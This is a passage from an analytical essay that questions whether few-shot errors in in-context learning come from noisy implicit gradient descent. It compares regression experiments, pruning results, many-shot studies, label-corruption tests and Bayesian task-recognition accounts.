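The evidence for a threshold comes from the error curve in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, where a transformer trained on regression with 20-dimensional inputs needed about 20 demonstrations to bring its error near zero. Yao and colleagues infer from the high error below that number that the implicit gradients are noisy, but they don't measure any gradients, and a high task error can have other causes.

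One part of the error is bias, which remains after averaging over all the demonstrations one might have drawn. In the two-demonstration example, the prediction for the query (1, −2) is 2 whether it is based on the first demonstration, the second, or both. The prediction doesn't vary, so this query has no noise. The correct answer is 4, and the whole error comes from stopping after a single step.

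Another cause is having too few equations. The first demonstration fixes the first weight at 2 but allows any value for the second, so no algorithm could recover the second weight from that demonstration alone. Gradient noise is different because it appeared in the earlier one-dimensional problem, where each example determined the weight completely.

With 20 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, least squares has just enough equations to solve for the weights, but the gradient is still very noisy. By the earlier algebra, the noise in each coordinate of a single-step estimate has variance $(d+1)/n$. At 20 demonstrations this is 1.05, while the true weights have variance 1. Reducing the noise variance to 0.01 would take 2,100 demonstrations.

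Several other tests by Garg and colleagues also indicate that the model lacked equations:

- When all the inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, the error was already down to 0.036 at 10 demonstrations. The threshold moved with the number of unknowns that mattered.
- When the query repeated one of 10 demonstrations, the error was about 0.001. When the query was perpendicular to every input in the prompt, the model predicted roughly 0 and the error was close to 1. A single noisy gradient step would also get repeated queries wrong, because the other nine demonstrations would disturb the prediction.
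- When the labels contained noise, the error followed a "double descent" curve like that of least squares, with a peak near 20 demonstrations. With barely enough equations, an exact fit has to absorb all the errors in the labels.

The formula gives zero gradient noise where this peak occurs, and it is invalid beyond the threshold. For 40 demonstrations and $N=20$, it gives a fraction of −0.03, but a variance cannot be negative. Meanwhile, the transformer's error on clean labels kept falling after 20 demonstrations.

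Language models have no obvious counterpart to the 20 dimensions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses ridge regression when tasks differ only along $r$ directions of a larger input space. The main estimation error then depends on $r$, although the unused directions can add some error. If something similar holds for language models, the number of demonstrations needed would depend on how much about the task remains undetermined after pre-training, so no single value of $N$ would suit every task.

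### Pruning small singular values

Only the pruning experiments in this argument use real language models. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value. Yao and colleagues kept only the pieces with the largest singular values. At a clipping rate of 0.995, they removed 99.5% of the possible rank.

They first pruned the first two and last two layers of GPT-J-6B and LLaMA2-7B and measured accuracy on three tasks. Moderate pruning of either early or late layers could raise accuracy. Heavy pruning of an early layer reduced accuracy to chance, while late layers could often be pruned heavily without this drop, and sometimes gave the best results at a pruning rate of 0.995.

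They then tested a simple procedure on seven tasks. They picked a late layer whose matrices have a high ratio of largest to smallest singular value, tried eight clipping rates on validation data, and applied the best one to the test set. The table gives the test scores in per cent, using F1 for COPA and accuracy for the rest. The model has to detect happiness in short conversations for EmoC, recognise paraphrases for MRPC, and choose the more plausible cause or effect for COPA.

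| Task | GPT-J, unpruned | Feed-forward pruned | Attention pruned | LLaMA2, unpruned | Feed-forward pruned | Attention pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.3 | 84.4 | 76.4 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| AGNews | 76.4 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 77.0 |
| EmoC | 69.0 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| MRPC | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| RTE | 56.9 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
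| CB | 58.2 | 67.3 | 58.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| COPA | 58 | 59 | 58 | 57 | 62 | 56 |

Pruning the feed-forward layer raised GPT-J's accuracy by nine points on SST-2, which has a large test set. The equally large gain on CB, which has a small test set, amounts to about five more correct answers. In half of the 28 comparisons, the score changed by less than one point. The procedure also requires labelled validation data, as many as 8,000 examples for SST-2, so the pruned model's results depend on many more labelled examples than its ten demonstrations.

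Yao and colleagues repeated the first experiment on SST-2 with 0, 4 and 10 demonstrations. Accuracy without pruning rose with the shot number, and pruning could improve accuracy at every shot number, including zero. The improvement at zero shots is hard to reconcile with the noise argument, because a prompt with no demonstrations has no implicit gradient to denoise. At least some of the benefit must have another source. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024), not about ICL, in which removing singular values sometimes improved the reasoning of language models.

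They also report that, after heavy pruning of early layers, accuracy collapsed more slowly when there were fewer demonstrations. Their explanation is that the implicit update is a sum over demonstrations, so pruning can remove more from a larger sum. That may be right, but it concerns the size of the update, not its noise. If pruning worked by removing gradient noise, it should improve accuracy most at low shot numbers, and they report no such pattern.

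The argument also uses "noise" for both the variation in gradients between sets of demonstrations and the small singular values of the trained weights, which are the same for every prompt. Yao and colleagues don't test whether pruning these singular values makes the model's output vary less between sets of demonstrations. The comparison of shot numbers used a single random seed.

The difference between early and late layers can also be explained without implicit gradients. Yao and colleagues observe that pruning layer $k$ affects every implicit update from that layer onwards, so 28 updates for the first layer of GPT-J and two for the second-to-last. But in any deep network, a change to an early layer passes through all the later ones.

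### Where pre-training enters the argument

To support their claim about pre-training, Yao and colleagues trained a transformer in the regression setting of Garg and colleagues and compared its error curves after different numbers of training steps. Because the curves differed, they conclude that the extent of pre-training affects the implicit gradients. The noise formula, however, has no term for pre-training. It contains $N$, $b$ and the single-example gradients, and they define the noise as the part that the shot number causes.

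An undertrained layer might instead take a step of the wrong size. Suppose that its learning rate is 0.5 in the two-demonstration example, instead of 1. For the query (1, 1), the single-demonstration predictions become 1 and −0.5, and the prediction from both becomes 0.25. The correct answer is still 1:

| Learning rate | Variance between single demonstrations | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
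| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Less training here increases bias and reduces noise, because a layer that has not yet learned to use the demonstrations takes no gradient step and so has no gradient noise. Other kinds of undertraining might increase the noise, for example if the layer attended to irrelevant features that differ between demonstrations. An error curve cannot distinguish between these cases.

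### Sampling variation without gradients

Part of the argument still holds despite these objections. If a model's prediction depends on an average over demonstrations, it will vary with which demonstrations are drawn, usually more so when there are fewer of them. But this is as true of nearest neighbours, kernel smoothing and any other method that pools examples as it is of a gradient step.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, provide both a proof and a measurement. They consider one layer of linear attention whose output is the average of $K$ demonstration terms and one query term. If the demonstrations are drawn independently, the variance of the output falls in proportion to $1/K$. As $K$ grows, the mean output moves from the zero-shot output towards the output for infinitely many demonstrations. The zero-shot output keeps a weight of $1/(K+1)$ in that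 mean, which is one fifth with four demonstrations. The proof uses no loss function and places no condition on the values.

They recorded the activation at the prompt's last token in a middle layer, called a task vector because it carries information about which task the prompt demonstrates. They used DeepSeek-Coder-7B and simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, with many random sets of demonstrations. The variance of the task vector fell roughly as $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of demonstrations, and so did the distance between its mean and the limit for long prompts. This is much better evidence of noise at low shot numbers than task error is, because it compares different draws of demonstrations directly. Since the mean also changes with $K$, variance explains only part of the difference between short and long prompts.

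Jiang and colleagues also found that the variation matters for accuracy. Inserting the average of many task vectors into a prompt without demonstrations worked better than inserting an individual one. Repeating the same demonstrations left accuracy and variation largely unchanged, while adding new ones raised accuracy and reduced variation. An average should behave this way, because repeated examples add no new samples.

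Another of their experiments shows why task error is a poor measure of noise. Replacing up to 40% of the demonstrations with incorrect ones made the task vectors vary more, relative to the distance between tasks, but hardly affected accuracy. The vectors can evidently vary a good deal before the model's answers change.

Jiang and colleagues measured the same ratio of variation to distance in training checkpoints of Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Before training, the ratio was flat across layers. As training went on, it began to fall in the early layers and rise again in the later ones. The ratio can fall either because the vectors for one task become more alike or because different tasks move further apart, so the result shows that training organises these representations, but not that it makes an implicit gradient less noisy.

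*Batch-ICL* (2024) has the model process each demonstration in a separate one-shot prompt, averages the resulting activations at one layer as if they were gradients from a batch, and inserts the average into a zero-shot pass. It reports better results than standard ICL. In the two-demonstration example, averaging the one-shot predictions 2 and −1 gives 0.5, the same as putting both demonstrations in one prompt. If ICL were simply one averaged gradient step, the method would therefore gain nothing. Its advantage must come from something this account leaves out, such as the effects of order or the way demonstrations influence one another in a longer prompt.

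### Separating variance from bias

A resampling experiment could test the argument properly. For each shot number, it would draw many sets of demonstrations, run the same queries with every set and record the probability of each answer. The variance is the spread of these probabilities between sets, and the bias is the distance between their average and the correct answer.

In regression, the candidate algorithms make different predictions for this experiment. The table gives the squared bias and the variance for inputs with 20 dimensions and labels without noise, on the scale where always predicting 0 scores 1:

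| Demonstrations | One full gradient step | One step at the best learning rate | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 + 4.20 | 0.65 + 0.16 | 0.56 + 0.19 |
| 10 | 0 + 2.10 | 0.46 + 0.22 | 0.25 + 0.25 |
| 20 | 0 + 1.05 | 0.26 + 0.25 | 0 + 0 |
| 40 | 0 + 0.53 | 0.12 + 0.23 | 0 + 0 |

Only the full step, with a learning rate of 1, produces errors that are entirely noise, and with up to 20 demonstrations it does worse than ignoring the prompt. A model that has learned to take smaller steps on short prompts replaces most of that noise with bias. At five demonstrations, four fifths of its error is bias, and its variance is lower than at 20. So even if ICL were gradient descent, poor results with few demonstrations would not have to come from noisy predictions. Least squares also produces variance with fewer than 20 demonstrations, because each draw of demonstrations determines a different part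 of the weights. Testing queries inside and outside the span of the demonstrations would reveal that cause.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) offers a useful template for experiments on language models. It uses 10 fixed sets of demonstrations for each shot number from 1 to 32, shares them across queries, balances the labels where possible and reports the standard deviation of accuracy between sets. Each answer is a single random sample from the model, so the standard deviation also includes sampling noise. Recording answer probabilities instead would remove this noise. Running each set in several orders would separate the effect of example order from the effect of example choice.

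If noise causes most of the errors at four shots, averaging the predictions from many four-shot prompts, each with a different set of examples, should give about the same accuracy as one long prompt. If bias causes them, averaging will help little. The average over $m$ sets still contains $1/m$ of the variance, so with too few sets, some of the variance would be mistaken for bias. Repeating the experiment with the same sets at several pre-training checkpoints would show whether further training reduces the variance, the bias or both.

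Even a large variance would not show that the model computes gradients, because any averaging method produces one. To test for gradient noise specifically, one would choose an inner loss, compute its gradient on each set of demonstrations, and use that gradient to predict how the set shifts the model's output. If these predictions matched the observed shift for each set, and did so better than predictions from nearest neighbours or least squares, the variation would be evidence for implicit gradient descent.

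## How language models respond as demonstrations are added

If noisy gradients cause the errors at low shot numbers, accuracy on real prompts should rise with the shot number and then level off, and the choice of demonstrations should matter less as more are added. The variance of an average over $n$ independent examples falls as $1/n$, so an eightfold increase in the shot number should divide the standard deviation by about 2.8.

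Most studies are an imperfect test of the formula because they report the spread of accuracy, not of individual predictions. A model can have the same accuracy with two prompts but get different queries wrong. Small errors also hardly affect the accuracy of a learner that is close to its best, so the spread of accuracy may shrink faster than the formula predicts. But averaging would not explain a slower decline once the model is well above chance.

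### From ten shots to thousands

Long context windows made large shot numbers practical around 2024. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token window on five classification datasets. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average.

Noise may have little to do with this gain. One of the datasets has 151 labels, and ten demonstrations can show at most ten of them. Choosing demonstrations that share words with the query also helped most when there were few demonstrations. On a dataset of banking enquiries, this method beat random choice by 51.5 points at one shot but by only 4.9 at 1,500, presumably because a large random selection usually includes a relevant example.

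Bertsch and colleagues then let each demonstration attend only to others nearby, while the query could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, demonstrations need to attend to one another only for gradient descent steps after the first. The result therefore fits a single step, or a search for similar examples, better than many steps on all the demonstrations.

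Stronger models of the time had less to gain from more demonstrations. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early as demonstrations on the 151-label task increased from 50 to 3,000. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 improved steadily on a dialogue task and a task about dates, but not on two tasks that needed more reasoning.

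Results on newer models are also mixed. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used demonstrations that include a worked solution, and obtained these accuracies (%) with GPT-5.2:

| Task | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Questions about detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

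Only the detective stories show a clear rise, of one or two points each time the number of demonstrations doubles. If the error came from gradient noise and fell as $1/n$, each doubling should add half as much as the one before. The gains are too small to determine the shape of the curve, but they don't show this slowdown.

### Spread between sets of demonstrations

Two studies measured the spread over random sets at shot numbers that differ by a factor of eight. Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*, ran Llama 3 8B on elementary mathematics questions with ten random seeds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, ran Qwen2.5-72B with five seeds on four datasets. In SMCalFlow and Break the model translates a request or a question into a formal structure.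 In HellaSwag it picks the likeliest continuation of a story, and in MNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The prediction in the table is the standard deviation at the lower shot number divided by 2.8:

| Task | Shots | Average score (%) | Spread at the lower number | Predicted at the higher | Measured at the higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 4 to 32 | 37.0 to 43.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
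| SMCalFlow | 128 to 1,024 | 38.2 to 52.7 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Break | 128 to 1,024 | 36.7 to 42.1 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| HellaSwag | 128 to 1,024 | 86.6 to 77.6 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.83 |
| MNLI | 128 to 1,024 | 61.6 to 55.1 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 1.75 |

Five seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the ratio of two such estimates can easily be off by a factor of two. The first three rows therefore agree well with averaging. They also fit the $1/K$ decrease that Jiang and colleagues found in task vectors. The last two rows miss the prediction by factors of about 16 and 4, which is too much to be explained by chance.

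The spread fell where extra demonstrations raised the score and grew where they lowered it. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the difference, because MNLI has the shortest examples of the four datasets. Averaging may well affect all five cases, but another effect outweighs it on HellaSwag and MNLI.

An average spread also hides large differences between queries. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, tested each training query with many random sets of demonstrations, each containing one demonstration per class. The model answered some queries correctly with most sets, others with only a few, and a third group with almost none. Errors in the third group cannot be due to an unlucky draw, so they look more like bias than noise.

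### Spread between orders

Reordering the demonstrations would have no effect under full-batch gradient descent, so Shen and colleagues used order as a test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of order with the effect of which demonstrations are chosen. They gave 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across sets under a fixed reordering rule.

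The second figure includes some of the order effect measured in the first, because a new set of examples also changes which example is in each position. If the effect of an order depends entirely on which examples are being ordered, the variances from order and choice add, and the choice of examples alone accounts for only 1.1 points. Much of the apparent sampling noise in a few-shot prompt could therefore come from the order of the examples.

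Online gradient descent can account for this, but then the noise need not fall as $1/n$. Suppose that every input is 1, the labels vary randomly around the true weight with variance 1, and the learning rate stays at 0.1. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the newest label. The variance of the weight settles at 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, and a longer prompt doesn't reduce it further. Averaging 19 examples would give the same variance. Recent examples dominate, so order still matters. If the learning rate instead shrinks as one over the number of examples so far, the weight is the plain average of the labels, and order has no effect.

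For simple tasks, the evidence is closer to a plain average, which doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predicted labels as shuffling ten. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B and found that average scores differed by at most about one point between random order and ordering by similarity to the query.

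On reasoning tasks the effect of order doesn't fade. Chung and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders of the same worked solutions:

| Model and task | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |

They conclude that the variation grows with the number of shots. With only five orderings, I would conclude only that it doesn't shrink. If the variation had fallen as it would under averaging, the value in the first row would have been 0.30 at 128 shots. For Llama 3.1 8B on geometry, the spread was 3.6 points at 16 shots and 6.3 at 90.

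Some orders of demonstrations are systematically better than others. Chung and colleagues arranged the same solutions so that the topic changed either smoothly or abruptly from one to the next. At 16 shots, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% on geometry with the smooth order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. At 128 shots, the geometry gap had almost disappeared, but the gap on number theory had grown slightly, from 2.4 to 3.2 points.

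Grouping demonstrations by label hurts performance more, lowering a Llama-2 model's score by 25.7 points at 1,169 shots in experiments by Bertsch and colleagues. It would also hurt an online learner, because a long run of one label at the end would pull its predictions towards that label. One could test this explanation by checking whether the language model's wrong answers favour the last label in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues suggest instead that demonstrations are more useful when examples with other labels are nearby.

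### Choosing demonstrations by their gradients

Zhang and colleagues, whose results on HellaSwag and MNLI contradict the noise argument, also provide the best evidence for it. They looked for 128 demonstrations whose average gradient was as close as possible to that of the whole training set, so that the chosen set would have little gradient noise. They computed the gradients in a smaller model, with respect to a few trainable vectors placed before the input, and then gave the chosen demonstrations to the larger model as an ordinary prompt.

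Choosing demonstration sets with well-matched gradients instead of random sets raised the average score over nine datasets from 53.2% to 58.1% in Qwen2.5-72B and from 54.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 70B. Choosing sets with badly matched gradients reduced performance, sometimes far below the level of random sets. By 1,024 shots, the advantage over random choice had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.15 on SMCalFlow and from 15.7 to 3.9 on MNLI. This is expected from the noise argument, since a larger random sample already has a less noisy gradient.

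However, a representative sample helps almost any learner. Label proportions were much closer to the test data's in the matched sets than in random sets, which would also help a method that merely counts labels or looks up neighbours. On MNLI, even with matched sets, the score fell from 77.3% with 128 demonstrations to 58.9% with 1,024. Gradient noise can't explain this fall, because the sample had grown eightfold.

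### When more demonstrations do harm

Other studies report similar declines. On mathematics and science benchmarks in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), increasing the number of shots from 8 to 250 or 400 lowered one score from 86.3% to 82.3% and barely changed two others. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes accuracy rising at first as demonstrations were added, then falling below its level with no demonstrations.

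The effect of adding demonstrations depends on the task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks that a model can do by finding a few similar examples from tasks that require it to use every example. The best models handled up to 64,000 tokens on the first kind, while many models got much worse at only 16,000 on the second. This fits poorly with the idea that the forward pass averages a gradient over the whole prompt, since such an average always uses every example.

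If in-context learning works like gradient descent, overshooting on long prompts could explain some of the declines in performance as demonstrations are added. But softmax attention largely avoids overshooting, which would in any case be a systematic error rather than noise.

Text with no information about the task can also change a model's answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added made-up words to prompts and found that individual predictions flipped even when overall accuracy looked stable. In GPT-5.4, one measure of the disruption kept growing from 10 to 10,000 tokens of such text, while in GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Because these changes occur without any examples to learn from, any study that compares short and long prompts needs a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

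*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) separates the effect of the demonstrations' length from that of their content in one model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The model's accuracy was 58.3% without demonstrations and 55.9% with them. Blocking the final token's attention to the demonstrations, while leaving them in the prompt, raised accuracy to 59.3%. In this test, accuracy fell because of the demonstrations' content, and the extra length, if anything, helped. An oversized or noisy gradient step could cause such a drop, but so could any misleading example.

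### Wrong labels

Experiments that change the labels test the gradient account more directly, because the gradient of a prediction error contains the label. In a task with two equally common classes, labeled 1 and −1, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the average gradient step from a zero initialization is $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original size. Getting a quarter of the labels wrong would halve the step, purely random labels would cancel it on average, and flipping every label would reverse it.

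Min and colleagues (2022) reported that replacing the correct labels with random ones hardly reduced accuracy on many datasets. A gradient step on random labels would have carried no useful signal, so the demonstrations must have helped in other ways, such as showing the format, possible answers and kind of input. Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels and found that larger models were more likely to follow the flipped labels, while smaller ones kept to the labels' usual meanings. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) summarises the two studies as showing that larger models use the mapping from inputs to labels more reliably, while smaller ones benefit mainly from format and topic.

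Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-Context Learning*, gave the same 16 examples to a model as demonstrations and as fine-tuning data, and replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. The scores are averages over six classification datasets, using macro-F1, which weights all classes equally:

| Wrong labels (%) | GPT-2 Large, ICL | GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned | GPT-J, ICL | GPT-J, fine-tuned |
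|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.9 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 44.8 |
| 25 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| 50 | 32.0 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| 75 | 29.8 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| 100 | 29.4 | 28.9 | 29.4 | 25.4 |

In GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, wrong labels lowered scores by 18 points with fine-tuning and by fewer than 9 with ICL. In GPT-J, which is about eight times larger, the drops were 19 and 18 points, respectively. ICL therefore responded to labels more like fine-tuning in the larger model, as expected if the strong correspondence holds only above some size. The test is weak, though, because the models scored around 50 on the two-class tasks even with correct labels, about the same as guessing, so the experiment could hardly have detected a reversed step.

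Kossen and colleagues (2023) asked whether ICL learns the relation between inputs and labels as conventional learning does. They found that predictions depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn new relations from it. But the models struggled to overcome preferences from pre-training and did not weigh all the information in the prompt equally. Gradient descent from pretrained weights also starts with those preferences, but it should overcome them given enough consistent examples and steps.

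Conflicting demonstrations clearly show that models weight examples unequally. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models had to infer a rule, such as the meaning of an unknown operator, from a few examples. Corrupting one example lowered scores by 16 points on average and by as many as 58, and scores still fell when the other seven examples were correct. In the two-class calculation, one wrong label in eight shrinks the step by a quarter without changing its direction. A wrong example can more easily disrupt an answer that has to be exactly right than a vote between two classes, but a drop this large is still surprising for a method that averages over examples.

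A model can also write the worked solutions used as its demonstrations. Chung and colleagues sampled one solution per question from Qwen3-14B and used these as demonstrations whether or not they were correct. Accuracy on number theory rose from 89.3% at 16 shots to 94.4% at 128, and it was higher at every shot number than with the dataset's own solutions.

This is hard to square with the strong correspondence. When a model samples text from its own distribution, the gradient of the log-probability of that text is zero on average:

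$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\nabla\sum_y p(y)=\nabla 1=0 .$$

A small fine-tuning step on such samples is therefore pure noise, and more samples should bring the result closer to no change, but ICL improved. The identity holds exactly only if the model would produce the solutions with the same probabilities where they appear in the prompt, and earlier demonstrations alter those probabilities. Even so, I find it hard to see where a steady gain of five points would come from. Llama 3.1 8B did better on geometry even with its own solutions that ended in wrong answers (35.6% at 16 shots) than with the dataset's correct ones (23.6%).

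### Uncertainty about the task

The rival Bayesian account attributes errors made with few demonstrations to reasonable uncertainty about which task the user means. In Xie and colleagues' (2022) version, the model starts with a prior probability for each task it encountered in pre-training, and each demonstration shifts those probabilities.

A case with two candidate tasks shows what this predicts. Suppose that the intended task has a prior probability of 10%. Three quarters of the demonstrations multiply the odds in its favour by 3, and the rest divide them by 3. The table gives the average probability of the intended task and its standard deviation between random sets. The last column shows how the spread would fall from four shots onwards if it followed the rule for averages:

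| Demonstrations | Probability of the intended task | Spread between sets | Spread under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The spread starts at zero, peaks while the two tasks are about equally likely, and then falls faster than the spread of an average would. Once the task is clear, further demonstrations add nothing. A noisy gradient estimate would keep improving slowly, and its spread would follow the last column.

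The measured spreads don't show such a collapse. In the three cases where the score rose, using eight times as many demonstrations reduced the spread by a factor of two to four, close to the 2.8 that averaging predicts. Accuracy also keeps rising over a long range of demonstrations on datasets with many labels, where the model has to work out how the labels apply as well as choose among known tasks. But stronger models plateau early on the 151-label task, and random labels have only a small effect. Both results fit recognizing a known task better than they fit a gradient step.

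Pan and colleagues (2023) divide ICL along these lines into task recognition, which identifies a familiar task, and task learning, which learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. They found that task recognition improved little with larger models or more demonstrations, while task learning improved with both. These results fit the label studies well. They also mean that a rise in accuracy can reflect both processes, though only task learning resembles training on the demonstrations.

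Tang and colleagues found direct evidence that models represent which task a prompt shows. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose demonstrations shared a relation, such as one between a person and a place, and then corrupted the prompts so that the demonstrations no longer shared it. Copying about 70 of the 4,096 activation dimensions from the original prompts restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and copying all the other dimensions restored none. Inserting the activations for a different relation shifted the answers towards that relation. The experiment shows that a compact representation of the task affects the output, but either Bayesian inference or gradient descent could produce such a representation.

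The shape of the accuracy curve has not distinguished between them either. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for how the probability of a correct answer grows with the shot number, with terms for the prior probability of each task and for how efficiently the model learns from each example. In GPT-2 models of several sizes, the formula fitted about as well as existing scaling laws. Its advantages are that its terms can be interpreted and that it correctly predicted when demonstrations would bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

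The two accounts can also coincide. If the possible tasks form a continuous range rather than a short list, a Bayesian learner narrows its estimate gradually. Tang and colleagues note that for linear tasks with normally distributed weights and label noise, the mean of the learner's updated beliefs is the ridge-regression solution, which gradient descent can also approach. The variance of that estimate also eventually falls as $1/n$, so the three cases that match averaging are evidence against a short list of candidate tasks, but not against Bayesian inference in general.

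## Evidence on the amount of pre-training

The amount of pre-training can be measured in training steps, distinct training tasks or tokens of text, and increasing different measures can have opposite effects on ICL. More steps on a few tasks can make ICL worse, while more tasks make it better. For language models, there is no settled way to count the tasks in a body of text.

A model with little pre-training may also use an algorithm other than gradient descent or make no use of the demonstrations, so its errors need not come from gradient noise or a poor step size.

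### A threshold in the number of training tasks

In most experiments on transformers trained on regression, every training prompt has a new weight vector. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed set of $M$ vectors and reused them throughout training. The inputs had 8 dimensions, each prompt held up to 16 input-label pairs, and the label noise had variance 0.25. Their main model was an eight-layer transformer trained for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, or 128 million prompts in all.

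Two predictors serve as reference points. If the only possible tasks are the $M$ training vectors, the best predictor is a Bayesian one that starts with equal belief in each of them. After seeing the demonstrations, it gives vector $w^{(i)}$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

and predicts with the weighted average of all $M$ vectors. If tasks can be any draw from a standard normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

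A one-dimensional example shows how they differ on a new task. Suppose that training used only the weights 1 and 3, the new task has weight 2.4, and every demonstration is the pair (1, 2.4):

| Demonstrations | Weight from the memorising predictor | Weight from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.36 |

Further demonstrations make the memorising predictor more certain of the wrong answer, while ridge regression approaches the right one.

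When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training prompts while keeping the number of tasks, $M$, fixed. When $M$ was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, the model memorised the tasks better and became less like ridge regression, as one would expect when it sees each task more often. Above the threshold, more prompts brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. Doubling the number of steps had nearly the same effect as doubling the number of prompts in each step, so the total number of prompts mattered more than the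 number of updates.

Below the threshold, more training on the same tasks makes ICL on new tasks worse, because the model learns a different algorithm that works as if the training tasks were the only possible ones. This memorising predictor converges to a wrong vector however many demonstrations it gets. If gradient noise were the cause, extra demonstrations would reduce the error.

The threshold rose to about 32,768 tasks for 16-dimensional inputs and 65,536 for 32-dimensional ones, both roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension. The memorising predictor would need exponentially more tasks as the dimension grew, because its training vectors would have to cover the whole space. A smaller, four-layer model had a threshold of only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks at eight dimensions. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also lowered the threshold but made the model somewhat less accurate.

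These experiments show which predictor the model resembles but not how it computes the answer, because gradient descent is only one way to approach the ridge solution.

### How much data one linear layer needs

Theory gives more detail for a single layer of linear attention that takes one gradient step from zero with a learned preconditioner $\Gamma$. For a query $x$, it predicts

$$\hat y=x^{\top}\,\Gamma\,\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ix_i\Big).$$

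In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) train $\Gamma$ by stochastic gradient descent, using one prompt from a new task at each step, so the numbers of steps, prompts and tasks all equal $T$. Their bound on how far the layer's error exceeds that of the best possible $\Gamma$ is a sum of two parts.

One part comes from the distance that $\Gamma$ still has to travel from its starting point, and it shrinks exponentially with training. If $\Gamma$ starts at zero, the layer's step starts at length zero and is too short until training has finished. The other part comes from having seen a finite number of tasks. It is of order

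$$\big(\psi^2\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2\big)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{T/\log T},$$

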